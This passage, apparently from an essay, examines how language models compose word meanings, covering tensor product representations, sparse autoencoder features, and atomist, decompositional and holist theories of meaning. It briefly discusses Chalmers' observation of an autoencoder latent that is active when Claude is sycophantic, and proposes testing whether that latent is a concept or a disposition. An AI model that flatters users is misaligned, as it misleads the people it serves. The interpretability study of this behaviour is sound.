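The models' answers were erratic. Accuracy on CompComb ranged from 45% to 96%, and training LLaMA-2 7B to follow instructions lowered its AddOne score from 78 to 18. Yet linear probes on the internal states of every model predicted the right answers on AddOne and PLANE better than chance. Dhar and colleagues conclude that models reliably develop compositional representations but do not reliably use them.

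The first half of that conclusion goes too far. A probe can do better than chance on AddOne by learning only that "alleged" usually makes the inference invalid, without any representation of "alleged thief" as a combination. Some of the poor scores may also have little to do with meaning. Five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33 on PLANE, the score a model gets by giving the same answer to every question in a balanced two-way test.

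### Addition, role maps and binding

The simplest rule for combining two vectors is to add them. Addition ignores order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same vector. One remedy is to multiply each word's vector by a matrix that depends on the word's role before adding:

$$r = Ax + By$$

Here $x$ is the vector for the biter, $y$ is the vector for the one bitten, and $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices. Another remedy is to bind each word to a vector for its role, as in Smolensky's tensor products.

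Let "dog" be (1, 2) and "man" be (2, −1). We can leave out the verb because it is the same in both sentences. Let the role map $A$ leave a vector unchanged and the role map $B$ swap its two entries. The representation of "dog bites man" is then (1, 2) + (−1, 2) = (0, 4).

| Rule | "dog bites man" | "man bites dog" |
|---|---|---|
| addition | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| a map for each role | (0, 4) | (4, 0) |

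The two remedies are closely related, because binding words to a fixed role is a linear map. For example, binding any word (a, b) to the role (1, −1) gives (a, −a, b, −b). Binding therefore generates all the role maps from one operation, so adding a role requires only a new role vector.

Giving an adjective like "fake" a role is not enough to explain how it changes a noun's meaning. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) notes that such "privative" adjectives are a challenge for compositional accounts because their meanings do not simply intersect with the noun's. A brown cow is a cow, but a fake gun is not a gun. Suppose the first entry of a noun's vector stands for how a thing looks and the second for how well it does its job, with a negative value meaning that it does not work. Let "gun" be (1, 1) and "diamond" be (1, 3). Adding (0, −2) for "fake" turns "gun"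 into (1, −1), which looks right but does not work, but it turns "diamond" into (1, 1), which still works. A matrix that reverses the sign of the second entry instead gives (1, −1) and (1, −3), so both fakes look right but do not work. Marco Baroni and Roberto Zamparelli proposed in 2010 that adjectives in general are matrices that act on noun vectors. On this view, "fake" can make the same contribution to every noun, but as an operation rather than an added direction.

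Even a perfect rule for how "fake" modifies a noun would not be enough, because the meaning of a phrase also depends on how its words are joined. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024) finds that language models generalise to new adjective–noun pairs without matching the full range of human judgments. One of its phrases is "counterfeit attack", which Llama 3 70B rated as definitely an attack, having taken it to mean an attack that involves counterfeits. That reading is reasonable if "counterfeit" is a noun, but if it is an adjective, the attack is a sham. A function of the two word vectors alone could not give both readings.

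### How a transformer could keep track of relations

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey mechanisms that could represent relations between features. They observe that attention works somewhat like the role maps, since each head multiplies the vectors it copies by its own matrix before adding them. A head that copies from the subject of a verb could write to a "subject slot" in the verb's vector. The match is inexact because a real head's matrix keeps only part of a vector, and the slots of different heads may overlap.

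*Attention as Binding* (2025) interprets attention as a soft form of binding. A head computes its weights by comparing a "query" at one position with "keys" at others, then copies "values" from those positions. On this reading, the keys encode roles and the values encode fillers. The comparison works best when the keys are nearly perpendicular and the head gives most of its weight to a few positions. This is an interpretation of the design, and a trained head might not use its keys for anything like a grammatical role.

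A transformer can also relate words without putting them into one vector, because it keeps a vector at every position. Wattenberg and Viégas describe two such mechanisms for which other researchers have found some evidence. One is a pointer, in which the vector at one word includes the position of another. The other, from a 2023 study by Feng and Steinhardt, is a shared identifier. Take the text "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome." The model could add one arbitrary label to the vectors at "Alice" and "Paris" and a different one to those at "Bob" and "Rome". A fixed matrix $A_{\text{id}}$ extracts the labels, and two tokens belong together if

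$$A_{\text{id}}\,t_1 \approx A_{\text{id}}\,t_2$$

If the extracted labels are (1, 0) for the first pair and (0, 1) for the second, swapping the labels would change all four vectors but not who lives where. The vector at "Paris" can therefore vary from text to text for reasons unrelated to the word's meaning. Such labels could account for some of the variation that Ethayarajh measured. They would also be hard for a sparse autoencoder to find, since they need not mean the same thing in different texts.

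Role maps would also make a sparse autoencoder learn the same feature twice. If a model represents pairs as $x + Ay$ and $x$ and $y$ draw on the same 1,000 features, a good autoencoder will find 2,000 directions, one for each feature $v$ and one for its copy $Av$. Wattenberg and Viégas call the copies echo features. An autoencoder might have one latent for "dog" in the first slot and another for "dog" in the second, which would look like two context-dependent concepts. If one matrix mapped many latents to their partners, that would be strong evidence that the pairs are one set of concepts in two roles.

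Echoes could also explain why a direction that predicts a model's behaviour sometimes fails to control it. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds a transformed copy of the previous token's vector to the current one. A probe might then detect toxic text through the copy, while the next word depends mostly on the original. They present this as a conjecture about idealised networks.

### Compounds, phrases and idioms

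Adding the vectors of the words in a short phrase predicts the phrase's vector surprisingly well. Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, tested six rules for predicting the vector of a compound word such as "bookstore" from the vectors of its two parts, using 8,956 compounds and four models that turn text into vectors. In the three newer models, from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, the sum of the parts' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 with the compound's actual vector. The best rule, a linear map fitted to the data, reached 0.87. In the Google and Mistral models, the vector for a phrase such as "red ball" was almost as close to the sum of its words' vectors as to the vector for "red-colored ball".

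BERT's sums had a cosine of 0.89 with the real vectors, higher than the cosine for any of the newer models, but the vectors of two random compounds in BERT were nearly as similar to each other.

Nagar and colleagues also tested 10,000 invented compounds, such as "zoodough", and addition predicted their vectors as accurately as those of real compounds. They infer that compositionality comes from the models' architecture and not from training, but this does not follow, because they tested only trained models. The equal performance also casts some doubt on whether addition captures meaning. If it did, one would expect it to do worse on the real compounds, which include "hamstring" and "dumbbell", whose meanings are hard to guess from their parts, while "zoodough" has no established meaning. Addition may instead reflect the letters or tokens that a compound shares with its parts. It would also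 give "boathouse" and "houseboat" the same vector.

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, tested whether adding concept vectors predicts the vectors of whole sentences. They used 2,458 sentences labelled with the concepts in them, such as "location", "theater name" and "genre" for a request to find an adventure film at a cinema in Newark. They left out one of the 90 combinations of labels at a time, estimated a vector for each label from the rest, and added the vectors for the missing combination's labels to predict its average sentence vector.

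| Model | Cosine with the real vector | Cosine with shuffled labels | Right combination among the five nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% |
| OpenAI's embedding model | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% |

With shuffled labels, the right combination was among the five nearest only 4 to 5% of the time, so the sums generalise well beyond chance. But Guo and colleagues also tested BERT at several stages of training, and the right combination was among the five nearest 44% of the time before any training and 48% after two million steps. Since an untrained network has learned no concepts, much of this success probably comes from words shared by sentences with the same labels.

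Idioms separate the two explanations better, because their meanings differ from those of their words. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (Liu and Neubig, 2022) fitted rules that predict a phrase's vector from the vectors of its parts, using 823,000 phrases from a collection of parsed English text and vectors from BERT, GPT-2 and two relatives of BERT. The most successful rule multiplied each part's vector by a number and added the results to a constant vector. For one version of BERT's phrase vectors, the numbers were 12 for the left part and 20 for the right.

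Liu and Neubig then checked whether the rule failed for phrases whose meanings don't come from their parts. Three people rated how much the meaning of each of about 1,000 phrases came from its parts, and the ratings had a correlation of at most 0.19 with how well the rule predicted the phrase's vector. The researchers had also matched each idiom with an ordinary phrase of the same grammatical form and similar frequency, such as "devil's advocate" with "baker's town". In the best model, the idiom's vector was the less predictable of the two in only 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The phrase vectors were therefore fairly predictable from their parts, even for some phrases whose meanings were not. Newer models may well do better, since these are old and small. The phrases also appeared without any context, so there was little to mark "devil's advocate" as an idiom.

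### Analogy parallelograms

If the step from a country to its capital is always the same vector, then the vectors for Austria, Vienna, Bern and Switzerland form a parallelogram. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, searched for such shapes among the sparse autoencoder latents of Gemma 2 2B and at first found mostly noise. They then examined the model's own vectors for related words and traced the noise to what they call distractor features, such as the length of a word.

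For example, suppose the first entry of a word's vector is its number of letters, and the second rises by 2 from a country to its capital. The step from "Austria" to "Vienna" is then (−1, 2), and the step from "Switzerland" to "Bern" is (−7, 2). Their cosine is only 0.68, although the part that concerns capitals is identical. Li and colleagues removed such distractors with linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions along which groups differ a lot compared with the variation within each group. This made the parallelograms much clearer, but part of the improvement is automatic, because the method is given the relation for each word pair and looks for directions that separate the relations. The result would be more convincing if the same directions improved parallelograms for word pairs not used to find them.

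Sentences can form parallelograms too. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, show that tensor products predict them. Take small networks that encode lists of numbers, and write ⟨2 1 7⟩ for the vector of the list 2, 1, 7. If each number is bound to its position and the results are added, then

$$\langle 2\,1\,7\rangle - \langle 3\,1\,0\rangle + \langle 3\,5\,0\rangle = \langle 2\,5\,7\rangle$$

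because the terms for 3 and 0 cancel, and 5 replaces 1 in the second position. In trained networks, the vector nearest to the left-hand side was the correct one 99.2% of the time. Zhang and McCoy found the same kind of structure in sentences like "the actor will see the chef". In ModernBERT, a recent version of BERT, changing the subject in the same way moved the sentence vector in nearly the same direction whatever the rest of the sentence was, with an average cosine of 0.89.

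Parallelograms show that slots contribute independently, but not that a word contributes the same underlying vector to every slot. A model with unrelated vectors for "actor as subject" and "actor as object" would still produce parallelograms, because the terms would still cancel. This matters for the dispute with Fodor because his explanation of systematicity requires shared parts.

### Fitting tensor products to language models

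A more direct approach is to fit tensor products to a network's own vectors. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) introduced the method for recurrent networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, apply it to seven language models, from GPT-2 XL to Gemma 3 27B. The approximation has the form

$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

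The researchers choose the roles in advance. Training then finds the word vectors $f_i$, role vectors $r_i$, matrix $W$ and offset $b$ that bring $E$ closest to the network's vector.

McCoy and colleagues' sentences included simple ones like "The spy helped the poet", which used 80 occupations and 16 verbs. They trained a separate network to reconstruct each sentence from the vector at the full stop alone, and it did so perfectly. It also did so perfectly when they replaced that vector with its tensor product approximation, which used subject, verb and object as the roles.

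The result depends on which roles are used, not just on how many. For lists of nouns, 12 roles based on position did much better than 301 roles based on the preceding word. Treating a sentence or list as an unordered collection of words did poorly, as expected, because it amounts to plain addition.

The approximation also works for new pairs of word and role, which matters because a large enough tensor product can fit almost anything. McCoy and colleagues fitted it to sentences in which "scientist" occurred but was never the subject, and it then worked for sentences with "scientist" as the subject. It could not have done so if the model used an unrelated vector for each pair. This result is the best evidence so far that language models apply a general rule to a constant underlying vector.

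To test whether a model uses this structure, the researchers replaced the vectors for the variable parts of the input in every layer of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model's behaviour remained largely unchanged on tasks that included arithmetic, syllogisms, short computer programs and turning active sentences into passive ones. The researchers could also edit individual roles. When they moved "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's, the model treated "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" as "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

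For more complex sentences, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer", roles based on a word's distance from the start and end of the sentence fitted the vectors at the full stop much better than grammatical roles did, so the roles are not quite the ones Fodor had in mind. A vector that records words in order is systematic in the way a written sentence is. But "the doctor helped the lawyer" and "the lawyer was helped by the doctor" put "doctor" in different positions, although the doctor is the helper in both, so something else in the model has to compute who helped whom.

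The test sentences are also easy to represent with a constant vector for each word. "Spy" and "poet" mean much the same thing as subject or object, and the sentences contain no idioms or phrases like "fake poets". The experiments show how models combine words whose meanings stay the same, but not what they do when the combination changes the meaning of one of its parts.

### A unit for "late" and "party"

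Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that some units represent what arises from a combination of concepts. A neuron that responds to both "late" and "party" might compute something about their relation, such as "fashionable", rather than store two unrelated concepts for lack of space. "Late" and "meeting" might instead give "problematic". Neither "late" nor "party" means "fashionable" on its own, so that meaning would belong to the pair.

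An ordinary neuron could do this. If "late" and "party" each have strength 1 when present and 0 when absent, a unit with the activation

$$\text{ReLU}(\text{late} + \text{party} - 1)$$

is active only when both are present. A unit that merely stores two concepts would respond to either one alone. Four kinds of sentence would tell them apart: late and punctual arrivals at parties and at meetings.

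The example above is an illustration that Claflin did not test. The experiment concerned formality and emotion in OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. Claflin trained a sparse autoencoder, then a second component that predicted what the autoencoder had missed, using weighted sums of its latents and products of pairs of them. The second component reduced the reconstruction error by 23%, but the sums accounted for 95.5% of the correction. When Claflin trained both components together, the sums alone reduced errors in the model's predictions by 50.9%, and adding the products raised this only to 51.9%. Weighted sums cannot produce a response that depends on two features occurring together, so most of the gain is not evidence for the proposal.

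One result suggested a real interaction. Changing one latent derived from the second component affected the scores of formal and emotional words in a way that the separate effects of formality and emotion did not explain (p = 0.027). However, this is weak evidence, since it is a single result in a small model and Claflin had picked the latent from 7,500 because its activity differed most between the types of sentence.

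Even a clear "fashionable" unit would not show that "late" had changed its meaning. Someone who learns that a guest came late to a party can infer that the guest was being fashionable while LATE and PARTY contribute what they always do. A classical system can draw such inferences and store them as new symbols. The unit would be evidence against constancy only if it replaced the usual contribution of "late". If the model still predicts that the guest missed the first hour, the ordinary meaning is intact. The unit might even follow a general rule, if it also responds to late arrivals at galas and receptions, combinations the model has rarely seen.

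### Systematic generalisation with changing constituents

A model that generalised systematically using constituents that vary with context would be a counterexample to Fodor and McLaughlin's argument, but its importance would depend on how the constituents varied. If a rule generates each variant from a constant vector and a role, as the "scientist" result suggests, the model supports Smolensky's tensor products. It gives much less support to his coffee example, in which the variants only resemble one another. To support that example strongly, the model would have to generalise using differences between variants that no constant vector and general rule could predict.

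These results leave room for such differences. Zhang and McCoy's tensor products explained more than 90% of the variance in sentence vectors from models built to produce such vectors, but for ordinary language models they report only that the figure was above 60%. The unexplained variance could be noise, or it could include the effects of one word on the meaning of another. McCoy and colleagues found that their separate network often reconstructed complex sentences more accurately from the approximations than from the real vectors, so the departures from the rule do more harm than good for recovering the words. They might still help to represent something that this test doesn't measure, such as how red "red hair" is.

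The experiments also bear on why development should reliably produce systematic networks, a question Chalmers left open. McCoy and colleagues trained several types of small network to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters, ten times for each combination of network and task. Tensor products with suitable roles approximated all of these networks well. When the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, which makes their original order irrelevant, an unordered collection was a good approximation. This suggests that training produces role binding when a task requires it. It only partly answers the question for people, because language models learn from text that systematic thinkers wrote, and the origin of human systematicity can't be explained that way.

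## Atomist, decompositional and holist readings of the evidence

A rule for combining the vectors for "dog" and "bites" does not explain why the vector for "dog" means dog. There are three main ways to explain this. The atomist reading is that each feature in the model has its meaning independently of all the others. The decompositional reading is that features are basic meanings, and a word's meaning is the sum of its features. The holist reading is that words and features get their meanings from how similar they are to other words and features.

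These readings are partly compatible, because whether a meaning has parts is a separate question from whether it depends on other meanings. A feature for dogs could have no meaningful parts and still get its meaning from its position among features for cats, barking and leashes. Fodor thought that most word meanings have no parts and do not depend on other meanings, so evidence that a feature is indivisible supports only the first of these claims.

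### The holist starting point

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, asks what theory of meaning language models seem to embody, without claiming that it is true of human language. The argument starts from the fact that a model trained on text can relate "dog" to other words but not to dogs. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, illustrate this with a toy table of how often three words occur near three others:

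| Word | near "paws" | near "bark" | near "wing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 50 | 77 | 3 |
| cat | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| bird | 0 | 10 | 47 |

The row for "cat" has a cosine similarity of 0.61 with the row for "dog" and 0.06 with the row for "bird". In 2013, word2vec replaced such counts with vectors learned by a small neural network, and transformers later adjusted each word's vector to its context. Grindrod argues that under both methods, a word's meaning still consists in its proximity to other words.

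Musil (2020), in *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, connects holism with a definition that goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege. Two expressions have the same meaning if exchanging them never changes whether a sentence is true:

$$M(\varphi) = M(\psi) \iff \forall x:\; T(x(\varphi)) = T(x(\psi))$$

Here $x(\varphi)$ is the sentence formed by filling the gap in $x$ with $\varphi$, and $T$ is its truth value. Musil finds a parallel in Skip-gram, a version of Word2vec that predicts the surrounding words from a word and so learns the word's vector from its contexts. Musil interprets CBOW, another version that predicts a word from its surrounding words, as atomist.

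That contrast is doubtful. The standard software adjusts the vectors on both sides of the prediction at every step, and every word is sometimes the one predicted and sometimes part of the context. Most current language models also predict a word from its context, so by Musil's reasoning they would be atomist too. The parallel with Frege is also loose, because his definition depends on which sentences are true, while training depends only on which sentences occur. Musil accepts that a collection of texts full of sentences like "Cats can fly" would produce a poor vector for "cats".

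### The feature composition view

Sparse autoencoders seem to offer an alternative to holism. Perhaps "king" means what it does because its vector contains features such as "masculine", "royal", "leader" and "head of family", rather than because it is close to "queen" and "prince". Grindrod calls this the feature composition view. It would also explain how context changes a word's vector. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the model's layers could remove "ferocious" and "dangerous" from "lion" and add "cuddly" and "soft". The view resembles a theory that Fodor developed with Jerrold Katz in 1963 and later rejected.

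One argument holds that the decompositional view must be true because an autoencoder rebuilds the vector for "king" by adding up features, so those features must be the parts of what "king" means. Grindrod objects by comparing this to printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many of the strips would be identical, and a stock of them would rebuild every word, but a strip that "cat" shares with "coal" is not part of the meaning of either.

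The analogy shows that rebuilding a vector from parts does not make the parts meaningful. But many latents, unlike the strips, are associated with a recognisable meaning. A latent for rivers is active at many different words related to rivers, and amplifying a latent can change a model's output to match its meaning. This is evidence that some latents have contents of their own, though they could still represent knowledge that accompanies a word rather than parts of its meaning.

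### "Growing" in *Moby-Dick*

To see what such parts look like, Grindrod examined a word from the opening of *Moby-Dick*, in "Whenever I find myself growing grim about the mouth". In the small autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues trained on a one-layer model, only four features were noticeably active at "growing":

| Feature | Activation, as a share of the feature's maximum |
|---|---|
| "grow" and its forms | 45% |
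| words that predict "me", "myself" or "I" | 15% |
| words ending in "-ing" | 12% |
| verbs of physical action or the body | 8% |

Each percentage is relative to that feature's own maximum, so it is not a share of the word's meaning. Grindrod chose the example because it is unusually clean, which should favour the feature composition view. Yet one feature supplies nearly all of what "growing" means, and that feature is little more than the word "grow". An atomist would expect this, since on that view "growing" is the concept GROW with a grammatical ending.

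Grindrod suggests that the last feature tracks verbs that go with body parts, as in "her nostrils flared", which would fit "grim about the mouth". But the model processes text from left to right, so "mouth" cannot have affected the vector at "growing". At most, the feature reflects a prediction that something about the body will follow.

Larger dictionaries do not obviously yield features closer to basic meanings. Grindrod randomly sampled 25 features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B, including ones for air conditioning systems, sports injuries, pilot credentials and a keyword in computer code. A Matryoshka autoencoder, which should favour general features, produced similarly specific ones.

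Such a small sample is a weak test, however. If a dictionary of 16,000 latents contained one latent for each of HowNet's roughly 2,500 sememes, a random sample of 25 latents would include about four of them. Grindrod's sample does include latents for salt, roofs and numbers. A better test would sample latents in proportion to how often they are active, because basic meanings should occur in many words.

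### Red without colour and half of "royal"

Fodor's residuum problem is a more general difficulty for decomposition. Removing UNMARRIED from BACHELOR leaves MAN, which is itself a concept. If COLOUR is part of RED, removing it should likewise leave whatever distinguishes red from other colours, but nothing seems to do that without already being a colour. And if the remainder is enough to pick out red things, COLOUR was redundant. The same problem arises for DOG and ANIMAL, and for CHAIR and FURNITURE.

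One reply is that the remainder of RED, once COLOUR is removed, need not be thinkable on its own, just as the Latin stem "puell-" is not a word. This is coherent, but a part without its own content is not a constituent in Fodor's sense. Another reply is that RED implies COLOUR without containing it, which solves the problem by giving up decomposition for RED.

Vectors suggest a third reply, because subtracting one vector from another always leaves a remainder. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) subtracted the vector for a broader concept, such as "mammal", from the vector for a narrower one, such as "dog". The two vectors had an average cosine of 0.72, and the remainder was nearly perpendicular to the broader concept's vector. These figures imply that the remainder is substantial, about as long as the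 broader concept's vector.

This fits the idea that "dog" is "mammal" plus something separate, but it could have a simpler cause. If the vector for "mammal" is close to the average of the vectors for individual mammals, the remainders left after subtracting it from each of them sum to roughly zero. Their average dot product with "mammal" must then also be close to zero, whatever the model has learned about dogs. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) offers another explanation, which suits a holist reading. It derives the arrangement of concepts like "owl", "bird" and "animal" from how often words occur near one another, without assuming exactly perpendicular concept directions.

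The problem gets worse when features have strengths. If "royal" is part of "king", a model could halve its activation, and it is hard to say what a half-royal king would be. Grindrod leaves this question open. Strength probably does not measure how much of a property something has. In "king of the jungle", a weak "royal" activation might instead reflect how little royalty matters there. Half of "royal" then makes sense, but the number describes how the model uses the meaning in one sentence, not the meaning itself.

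The decompositional view is also more plausible if a part of a meaning can be present to a degree. Traditional definitions had to include a part or leave it out, which may be one reason so few of them worked. Grindrod adds that features extracted from large amounts of text are a new kind of evidence for semantic parts, even though psychologists have found little sign of such parts in people. These are good reasons to keep looking for decompositions, but the "growing" example is not a successful decomposition.

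### Which features are concepts

Some features may not be concepts. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses an autoencoder with 34 million latents for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, about 100 of which are active at a time. One latent is active when the model is being sycophantic. A person can flatter someone without having the concept of flattery, so this latent may correspond to a disposition of the model. A latent for unsafe code may correspond to a whole proposition, that this code is unsafe. Others might represent an attitude such as uncertainty.

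Comparing the contexts in which a latent is active could help to sort these cases. If the sycophancy latent represents a concept, it should also be active when the model calmly describes a flatterer in a novel. If it is active only when the model flatters the user, it is better described as a disposition. Under any of the three readings, a test like this is needed before treating every latent as a unit of meaning.

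Grindrod observes that the method looks atomist, since it produces a flat list of separately labeled features with no stated relations between them. But the flatness comes from the method, and the list leaves out the fact that features with similar meanings tend to have similar directions in the model's vector space. An atomist can accept this and explain it by the similarity of the things represented. The features for dogs and cats would have similar directions because dogs and cats are alike, not because either feature gets its meaning from the other.

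Atomists have more trouble explaining what gives a feature its meaning. On theories like Fodor's, DOG means dog because dogs cause it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014), such theories lack a convincing way to separate errors from correct uses, and they work much better for "cat" than for "of" or "unless". The first problem arises with a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Chalmers notes that other bridges can activate it too, which might be an error or might mean that the latent represents a certain type of bridge.

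The latent's effects suggest the narrower meaning, because amplifying it made Claude talk obsessively about the Golden Gate Bridge. But an atomist who relies on this evidence is using the latent's connections with the rest of the model to decide what it means. The atomist can reply that these connections only reveal a meaning that something else determines, but then has to say what determines it.

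### Standing meaning and unlimited change

Grindrod's earlier paper, *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, applies a debate about human language to transformers. Contextualists hold that context can change what any word contributes to a sentence. For example, "The leaves are green" may be true of brown leaves painted green if the speaker is decorating a room, but false if the speaker is a botanist. Their opponents, the minimalists, hold that words and sentences also have a meaning that does not depend on context.

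Grindrod argues that transformers combine the two views. The static embedding is a standing meaning and carries semantic information. In BERT, for example, the nearest neighbours of "horse" include "dog", "cattle" and "bike". Attention then modifies this vector, and the design does not limit which parts of the context attention uses or how much it changes the vector.

If this is right, a word enters the model with the same standing meaning in every sentence but almost never contributes exactly that meaning to the sentence. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation of systematicity requires that contribution to be constant. The standing meaning also need not be a single concept, since the neighbours of "rock" include both "boulder" and "punk".

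"Unlimited" describes the design, but it may not describe what a trained model does. The attention matrices are fixed after training, and they may change word representations in regular ways. McCoy and colleagues' result for "scientist" suggests that at least some of these changes follow a general rule. Under such a rule, a word would still make a constant contribution, but in a less obvious form.

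### Whether holism makes meanings unstable

Fodor and Lepore's best-known objection to holism is that it makes meanings unstable. If a word's meaning depends on its relations to all other words, a change to any word changes every meaning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone who stopped believing that dogs are good pets would then mean something new by "dog" and "pet". That person would not have changed their mind about any single claim, and two people who seemed to disagree about dogs would be using "dog" with different meanings.

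Grindrod and colleagues reply that only a word's relations to nearby words matter, not its exact position. Rotating the whole space changes every word's position but not which words are its neighbours. To see how stable neighbours are, they counted the words that occur within ten words of each other in Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words. They then added a story by Ernest Hemingway with fewer than 1,500 words and repeated the calculation.

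| Word | Uses in Stein | Uses in Hemingway | Nearest words before | Nearest words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| know | 1,405 | 3 | understand, it, see | understand, it, see |
| glass | 2 | 5 | chandeliers, prisms, brocade | saucer, waiter, table |

All the similarities for "know" changed slightly, but its nine nearest neighbours stayed in the same order. "Glass" changed a great deal, as it should, because Hemingway uses it to mean a drinking glass. On this view, instability is limited and often informative.

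A larger experiment added 21 million words of philosophy to 143 million words of Wikipedia. The neighbours of "can" hardly changed. "Atomism" went from 9 uses to 671 and still kept seven of its ten nearest neighbours, including "hermeneutics" and "Marxian". These neighbours occur in similar texts to "atomism" but do not have similar meanings, so a stable list of neighbours may show only that a word's topic is stable.

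The reply may also be circular, because it depends on "understand" being the same neighbour before and after the change, and a holist cannot take for granted that "understand" has kept its meaning. Identical spelling does not establish this, since "gift" means a present in English and "Gift" means poison in German. A holist can respond by comparing the whole pattern of relations at once.

Shang and colleagues made such a comparison across 19 language models. They used some of the inputs to fit a rotation from one model's vectors to another's, then tested the fit on the rest. The step from one concept to another, such as from "cat" to "dog", had an average cosine of 0.91 between models, while the two models' vectors for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.36.

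Part of that gap arises because the average vector differs between models, and subtracting one word's vector from another's removes that average. Suppose "dog" and "cat" are (3, 1) and (3, −1) in one model and (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) in another. Subtracting "cat" from "dog" gives (0, 2) in both models, although the two vectors for "dog" have a cosine of −0.8. The figure of 0.91 is still good evidence that separately trained models learn similar relations, as holism requires. It does not refute atomism, because models with independent concepts of the same things could also have similar relations between those concepts.

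Holists also have to say how similar two meanings must be for people to understand each other. Grindrod and colleagues suggest that understanding may come in degrees. For example, a guest who says yes to peas and gets marrowfat peas has been understood, but not perfectly. This is plausible for conversation but less satisfying for logic, where an argument is valid only if its words have exactly the same meaning in the premises and the conclusion.

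Holism has more trouble explaining changes within a single prompt than changes in the training text. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) reports that the relations between numbers stay similar across tasks, even though each task uses a different part of the vector space. But *Context Is King* (2026) reports that relations stated in a prompt can override the ones a model has learned. The vectors for the days of the week normally form a circle, and when a prompt gives a different order for a cycle like this, the vectors follow the new order.

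If relations between vectors determine meaning, "Monday" has a different meaning in that prompt. It seems more natural to say that the word keeps its meaning and the prompt introduces an odd assumption about Mondays. A holist could reply that only the relations learned in training determine a word's standing meaning. But the holist would then need a principled way to separate those relations from the ones in the prompt, much like the distinction between meaning and belief that holists usually say cannot be drawn.

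### Whether features can be counted

Grindrod concludes that holism can accommodate SAE features by treating them, like words, as items in the network of similarities. The remaining worry is that a network needs separate items, but features are directions in a continuous space. There is always another direction between any two, so there might be infinitely many features.

Grindrod replies that most directions between features would have no meaning. There is no concept halfway between salt and air conditioning, or between Helen Keller and Jane Goodall, whose features lie close together in Claude. This reply is convincing for concepts of individual people but less so for colours, since orange lies between red and yellow. Grindrod accepts that meaning may be only partly discrete. An infinite number of features would be a smaller problem for the holist than saying which directions have meaning,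 because similarity is defined for any two directions, even if nobody can list them all.

To investigate which directions a model uses, a researcher could amplify a series of directions between two features and observe the output, since intuitions about human concepts are not enough to determine this. If the output switches abruptly from one topic to the other, the features are probably separate units. A smooth series of intelligible topics in between would suggest a continuum.

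### Experiments that could separate the readings

Many of the results so far fit more than one reading, but three experiments should produce different outcomes.

| Experiment | Atomist | Decompositional | Holist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the "animal" direction from the vector at "dog" | the word still means dog | the model loses what dogs share with other animals but still predicts barking | no definite prediction |
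| Train a second model on the same text without any mention of cats | the "dog" feature responds to the same things and has the same effects | it changes only if the model loses a basic feature that dogs and cats share | it changes, and more than features unrelated to cats |
| State a new order for the days of the week, then ask for the French for "Monday" | still "lundi" | still "lundi", unless the prompt changes other features too | probably still "lundi", but related predictions should shift |

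The experiment on cats is the most direct test of whether features depend on one another. It would need several models trained on each version of the text, because even models trained on identical text differ somewhat by chance. It would also need a control that removes an equal amount of text about something unrelated, such as bridges. If removing the text about cats changed what activates the "dog" feature and what the feature does, but removing the text about bridges did not, the atomist would have to explain why a supposedly independent meaning depends on related concepts.
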